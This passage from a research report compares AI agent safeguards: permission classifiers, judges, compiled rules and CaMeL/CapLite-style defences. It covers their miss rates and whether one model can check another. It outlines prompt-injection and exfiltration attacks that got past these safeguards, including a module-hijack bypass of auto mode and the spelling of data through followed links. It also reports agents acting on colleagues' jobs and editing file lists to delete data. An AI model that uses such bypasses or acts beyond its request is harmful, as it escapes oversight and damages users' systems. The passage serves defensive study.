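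The study probably underestimates how well a careful user would do. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. They also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests a person who sees only a few prompts would do better. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

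Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. The miss rate across all attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, then fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. So the improvement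 seems real, though perhaps a little smaller than the overall drop.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
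| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so we can learn very little about the classifier from the zeros. We can learn more about Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. The zeros are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4% for similar attacks, because the test had only 72 distinct scenarios, and repeating a scenario ten times is not the same as testing ten different attacks.

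OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in either vendor's own browser tools.

Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose setup instructions look routine. An outside researcher reported defeating auto mode in August 2026.

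### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got a very different result. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests were often vague, and each system contained similar items that the agent wasn't supposed to touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with nearly the same name.

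The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything outside the request, and then checked whether auto mode had blocked it:

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

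The file edits belong to the second tier, which auto mode allows without a check. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files instead, which counted as deleting them in the test.

That part of the result may not apply to many real systems, where editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. But some companies control live systems through files in a project folder, and for them the gap is serious. It also seems to remain in a later version of Claude Code. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested that version, notes that file operations already allowed in the working folder still skip the classifier.

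The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check, so the edits don't explain most of the problem. A likely reason is that auto mode hides the results of the agent's search from the classifier, which would need them in order to tell that a job belongs to a colleague. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it checked, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own sessions. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

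The published miss rates for auto mode differ so much because each test counted different things:

| Test | What counted as dangerous | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original version | 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 17% |
| Anthropic, original version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 actions on items outside the request | 81.0% |
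| Apollo Research, strengthened version | Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | A clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 11.0% |

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81.0% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their test to be hard and included actions that never reached the classifier. Unlike a command that sends passwords to a stranger, cancelling a job looks harmless unless the judge knows whose job it is.

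Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the stress test, giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This may help with code branches but probably not with a colleague's computing job. Ji and colleagues tested only one model and ran each request once.

The lower figures are a fair guide to how auto mode would handle blatantly harmful commands at a company. If the company's agents work on shared systems and its users give vague instructions, the stress test is a better guide to the risk.

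### What a judge costs

A judge makes a model call for every action it reviews. Conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with Yu and colleagues' rebuilt version of PolicyGuard and 21.3 seconds with their compiled rules. The judge made 347 model calls in 250 conversations. The compiled rules made none and took about 3 microseconds per decision.

The two approaches didn't differ significantly in completed tasks. Kang and colleagues found that their judge did better than fixed rules, but those rules couldn't use the conversation at all, while the rules of Yu and colleagues record whether the customer has confirmed a change.

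The choice of judge model affects speed and quality. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the judge added between 13.0 and 44.8 seconds per task. With a smaller judge for GPT-5.4, the average task took 32.8 seconds, compared with 32.4 seconds without a judge. But a weaker judge can make worse decisions. When Yu and colleagues ran the judge on a local model, the agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts only 16% of the time, compared with 32% under the fixed rules.

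A model trained specifically for this job can be much faster. The model in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) added about 0.27 seconds to a ten-step task in which the agent needed nearly 3 seconds per step. But it was far from sufficient, raising the share of tasks completed within the policy only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

A slower judge can be worth using if it lets the agent complete more ordinary tasks. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared its own system, which checks actions against an editable tree of policies, with a general model acting as judge. Neither let an attacker reach a complete goal. The general model took 4.80 seconds per task to review actions, compared with 1.33 seconds for Jev-Guard, but the agent completed 57 of 64 ordinary tasks with the general model and 51 with Jev-Guard.

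A delay of a few seconds hardly matters before a payment, but it matters much more for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls, so both vendors let routine actions skip the judge. If the reviewer gets too many requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox so that it covers their ordinary work.

### Choosing between a judge and a fixed rule

A fixed rule is better when a program can get the answer from data that an attacker can't change, especially if a mistake would be permanent. A judge is more useful when the answer depends on what someone meant, or when the possible actions are too varied to list. For the office assistant, the decisions might divide as follows:

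| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Does the account belong to Acme? | Fixed rule, using the supplier register |
| Has the company already paid this invoice? | Fixed rule, using the payment records |
| May the assistant open the payroll? | Sandbox |
| Did "sort out the Acme thing" mean "pay it"? | Judge, which asks the user if in doubt |
| Does a reply to Acme reveal another supplier's prices? | Judge |

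The fixed rules should run first, and the judge should only be able to refuse an action they allow or refer it to the user. Then, even if a forged invoice misleads the judge, the judge can't approve a payment to the forger that the rules block. The judge can still mistakenly block legitimate work or let a tactless e-mail through, and the company has to decide whether it can accept those mistakes.

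The user should give the final confirmation for payments. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

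## Whether one model can be trusted to secure another

When a model drafts an agent's rules or judges its actions, the model's mistakes can remove the agent's protection. Critics, researchers and vendors disagree about how much this matters. Some ask whether an attacker can ever get past the protection, others ask whether a model or a program makes the final decision, and others compare the model with the person who would otherwise do the job.

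### The demand for guarantees

Willison (2022) wrote in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* that in security "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", because attackers will find the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

He also pointed out that a guard model may receive the same hostile text as the model it protects. In one of his examples, a planted message contains an instruction for the main model, followed by one telling the injection detector to report that nothing happened.

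Willison contrasted this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into something like a web form. Programmers have a defence that always works if they apply it correctly, so when an attack succeeds, they know what to fix. If an attack gets past a model and someone adds another model, nobody can tell whether the vulnerability is fixed. Willison would trust only an enforced separation between instructions and untrusted text, but he accepted that 95% protection may be enough for some applications.

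Willison (2026) describes two attacks that illustrate the point about repairs. The first exploited a fixed rule that limited which web addresses Claude could open. The rule allowed links on pages that Claude had already fetched, so a researcher built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer allowing those links.

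Johann Rehberger found the other attack, which targets auto mode, and claims it works 80% of the time. The agent unpacks a downloaded archive and runs code that loads a standard Python module. That module loads a malicious file from the archive instead of the genuine file with the same name. In a few runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command it used to do so. Anthropic couldn't fix this by deleting a single line from a classifier, although a sandbox would limit the damage.

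In March 2026 Willison was still unconvinced by AI-based protections because they are non-deterministic. This is probably the weaker part of his objection, since a model that always gave the same answer to the same input would still be wrong about some inputs, and an attacker who found one of them could exploit it every time.

He has since acknowledged that training makes the newest models much harder to trick. In one public challenge, about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by e-mail from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. He still wouldn't use such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

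### Letting a model propose and a program decide

Yu and colleagues let a model draft rules, but a program checks the draft and makes every decision. The program takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. Yu and colleagues think the draft would still need checking if a better model wrote it, since a leading commercial model made some of the same structural mistakes as their smaller one.

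The rules don't depend on which model runs the agent. When Yu and colleagues switched the agent to Llama-3.3-70B, the rules still stopped every banking attack, by AgentDojo's count. On the airline tasks, the share of changes that broke policy fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. With the rules, the agent made only 28 changes, down from 413, but completed significantly more tasks.

A program isn't necessarily more accurate than a model. In *ToolGuardian*'s 20 scenarios, a model with explicit rules did as well as a logic program. An attacker can't persuade a program to ignore a rule, but the program is only as safe as its rules and the facts they use.

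### Comparing the model with a tired person

Anthropic compares its classifier with the people it replaces. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, who said the risks from prompt injection and data theft under auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". In Anthropic's study, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Even Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompts.

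The essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* presents the related argument that AI could make it affordable to adopt security policies that would take people too much work. For example, a company could have a model check every outgoing e-mail for another supplier's prices, a job it would be unlikely to pay a person to do.

The comparison with people is reasonable, but instead of using a judge or asking for constant approval, a company can use a sandbox and ask for approval only when it matters. Also, nobody in the tester study chose the dangerous commands to fool the classifier. A real attacker can practise on their own copy of Claude Code until something works, then use it against many people, so an average catch rate is a poor guide to that attacker's chances.

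### Fifteen models writing their own defences

Xu and colleagues tested whether models can write their own defences. They ran 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and two with 32 and 35 billion. Each model acted as the agent under attack and also wrote its own defence. They tested each defence against 929 attacks per model, or 13,935 in total.

They compared CapLite, their own system, with four others. Xu and colleagues describe what the model writes in each:

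- **Progent:** a policy on which tool calls to allow, which the model can update during the task.
- **IPIGuard:** a graph of the planned tool calls and how they depend on each other. The model writes it before reading any tool results, and code then follows it.
- **DRIFT:** a planned sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments. A validator compares the agent's calls with both.
- **CaMeL:** a program that carries out the task. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and applies security policies that CaMeL's developers wrote.

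| Defence | Models with a successful attack | Successful attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 2,322 (16.7%) | 59.4% |
| Progent | 14 of 15 | 676 (4.9%) | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | 13 of 15 | 435 (3.1%) | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | 11 of 15 | 214 (1.5%) | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | 3 of 15 | 20 (0.1%) | 24.9% |
| CapLite | 0 of 15 | 0 | 28.1% |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model's output determines what is allowed, so a mistake can let an attack through. On Llama-3.1-8B, more attacks succeeded with IPIGuard (71) than with no defence (33).

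In CaMeL, the model's program determines only which steps to run, while the developers' policies determine what is allowed. A bad program therefore usually causes the task to fail rather than letting an attack succeed. With eight models, CaMeL still had no working program in more than 15% of runs after up to ten rounds of repairs. The worst was Granite-4.2-8B, which returned no code in 68% of runs.

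CaMeL's low attack rate is therefore evidence for letting a program decide, but not for letting a model write the permissions. CaMeL also completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent, though the gap is smaller with better models. Yu and colleagues cite CaMeL's own evaluation on six model configurations, where the gap ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

### Why larger models did not write safer rules

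The attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% for the largest, and from 0% to 12.7% in the Gemma-4 family. Larger models follow instructions better, including an attacker's, so the policy has more attacks to stop.

The results for Qwen3 show that the policies didn't improve enough to make up for this:

| Model | Attacks with no defence | Attacks with Progent | Ratio |
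|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 278 | 132 | 47% |

Progent cut successful attacks by roughly half for both models, but the larger one started with more than four times as many.

Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's capability and how often its defences failed. With the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Progent cut successful attacks from 211 to 22. Granite-4.2-8B did about as well, with a drop from 296 to 26, although it couldn't write programs for CaMeL.

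The study has several limits. It didn't include the large commercial models that companies are more likely to use for writing policies, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Progent's developers reported an attack success rate of about 1% with GPT-4o. The researchers were also testing rivals to their own system, although they say they kept the original algorithms and prompts and changed only the connection to the models.

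The most important limit is probably that each model wrote rules only for itself. The study doesn't test having a large model write rules for a small one, which a company could do because writing the rules takes far fewer model calls than running the agent.

### What CapLite guarantees

CapLite avoids model-written permissions by accepting only values that the user stated. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and the tool documentation, and plans up to ten calls. It must include every call that will change something.
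2. The model looks up missing information with read-only tools.
3. Code extracts possible values from the results, and the model chooses among them. It can't write a value of its own.
4. Before each change, code checks that every deciding argument exactly matches a value in the request. Otherwise it refuses the change or asks the user to confirm the value.

Let *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ be the planned changes, and let *G*(*q*) be the set of values that the user's request *q* states. CapLite guarantees two things:

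- The changes it makes are *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ for some *k* ≤ *n*, in that order.
- Every deciding argument *v* in these changes satisfies *v* ∈ *G*(*q*), unless the user confirmed *v*.

An attacker's text therefore can't add a payment or redirect one to an account that the user neither named nor confirmed. Both parts of the guarantee matter. In a test on eight models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the final check, and 53 succeeded when they instead let the model add changes after reading tool results.

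The guarantee doesn't cover the text of a message or the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues left out 20 attack cases per model in which the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the answer, because CapLite doesn't stop such attacks.

CapLite also completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agents, 28.1% compared with 59.4%. The main cause was poor planning by small models, with wrong or missing planned changes in 43% of the failures. Requests for confirmation accounted for only 8–12%, and these counted as failures because the test had no user to answer them.

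In the Acme illustration, CapLite would find an account number in the invoice and ask the office assistant's user to confirm it. If the invoice is forged, the user sees the forger's account number, and the guarantee depends on whether they check it.

### Using a second model as a check

A company could have a second model review the first model's rules or decisions, and let either model refuse. This helps less the more often both models miss the same problem.

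Let *X* be 1 when the first reviewer misses a dangerous case and 0 when it doesn't, and let *Y* be the same for the second. Their miss rates are *p* and *q*, and *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. Both reviewers miss a case when *XY* = 1. The average of *XY* is the product of the two averages plus the covariance, so:

joint miss rate = *pq* + *r* √(*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent (*r* = 0), 1% of these cases get past both. If *r* is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second reviewer catches less than half of the cases the first one missed.

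The second reviewer also has to be good. If the first reviewer misses 10% of cases and the second misses 90%, together they still miss 9%, even if their errors are independent. Anthropic's testers were a second reviewer of this kind, and their refusals would have added almost nothing to the classifier's.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't *r*.

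Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers. Buying from two vendors doesn't ensure that the models differ. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

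Two later studies measured *r* directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models.

For a panel of *n* judges with average correlation *r*, Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent judges:

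effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With *r* at 0.39, no number of extra models would raise this above about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different providers barely helped. Across six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 between Google's own models.

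The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. This table applies the formula to these results, assuming that each reviewer misses 10% of cases:

| Pair of reviewers | *r* | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Leading and small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Average pair on Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

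The assumed error rate of 10% is too low for the small models, which were wrong about a third of the time. With error rates of 8% and 34%, the formula gives a joint error rate of about 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. So adding a small model might still catch slightly more than adding a second leading one, but it would probably also refuse much more legitimate work.

None of these studies measured *r* for security rules. *r* could be much higher during an attack, because an attacker can write text that misleads both reviewers.

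### Making the second model more independent

Using a reviewer from a different model family helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 weren't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have done better than Claude alone because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of Claude's reviews.

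Different models seem to have different strengths. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex was better at noticing ways that code could leak data, while Claude was better at noticing problems with logins. Together they caught all 199 vulnerable cases. The benchmark used the same cases to find the models' blind spots and to score the pair, so new cases would be a harder test.

A single comparison between two models can be misleading, because the same model may find different problems each time it runs. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that Codex found four serious problems that Claude missed, but cautions that the difference in model family may not be the reason, because nobody ran the same model twice for comparison.

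Separate evidence may matter more than a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios. When different models voted on the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% for checks that used independent sources. In the office assistant example, a second model that reads the same forged invoice will get the same false account number. It should instead receive the request, the draft rules and the supplier register.

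*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) also argues that using a different model isn't enough without an outside reference. Two models from different companies can't identify Acme's real account if neither has a trustworthy record of it.

Models can often recognise vulnerabilities in their own code when asked to look for them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that one model shouldn't write, review and test the same software, because it will have the same blind spots in each role. But *Broken by Default* (2026) found that the overlap is far from complete. When researchers asked models to look for security problems in 89 pieces of their own code that a solver had proved vulnerable, the models recognised 70 (78.7%). The test included no safe code, so it doesn't measure how often models would raise a false alarm.

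A good question has an answer that a program can check. In this illustration, the second model receives the draft rules for the Acme payment with this prompt:

```
These rules control an office assistant.
Name up to five calls, or series of calls, that the rules
allow but the user's request does not need.
Give exact arguments.
```

If the model reports that the assistant can pay ACME-001 twice, a program can test this by running both calls through the enforcement point. If the problem isn't real, the enforcement point will block at least one of the calls, and nobody has to read the report. This check finds only rules that are too loose, and the model may still miss some of them.

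### What would change each view

Willison's objection would be much weaker if independent attackers kept failing for months, even when they knew which guard they faced and could retry as often as they liked. The zeros in the test Anthropic commissioned are a start, but Rehberger's attack came within weeks of their publication. A model interface that reliably separated instructions from data would also meet the condition Willison set in 2022. His objection would be stronger if an attack like Rehberger's caused serious damage at a company that relied on a classifier alone.

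The case for letting a program decide would weaken if policies that passed every check still let through about as many attacks as a good judge does. Xu and colleagues' narrower claim, that the agent's own model shouldn't write the permissions, needs testing on large models with reasoning turned on. In a separate test, a strong model should write the rules for a weak agent. If attacks almost never succeeded and the agent kept most of its utility, CapLite's strict limits would be hard to justify for companies that can afford a strong model.

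Anthropic's comparison of the classifier with people should be tested in an experiment that randomly assigns users to either the classifier or a sandbox with only a few approval prompts. The users should work on their own projects, and the attackers should be able to adapt to either defence. If people who saw only a few prompts caught more attacks than the classifier, Anthropic's case for replacing people with it would fail, at least for the actions that matter most.
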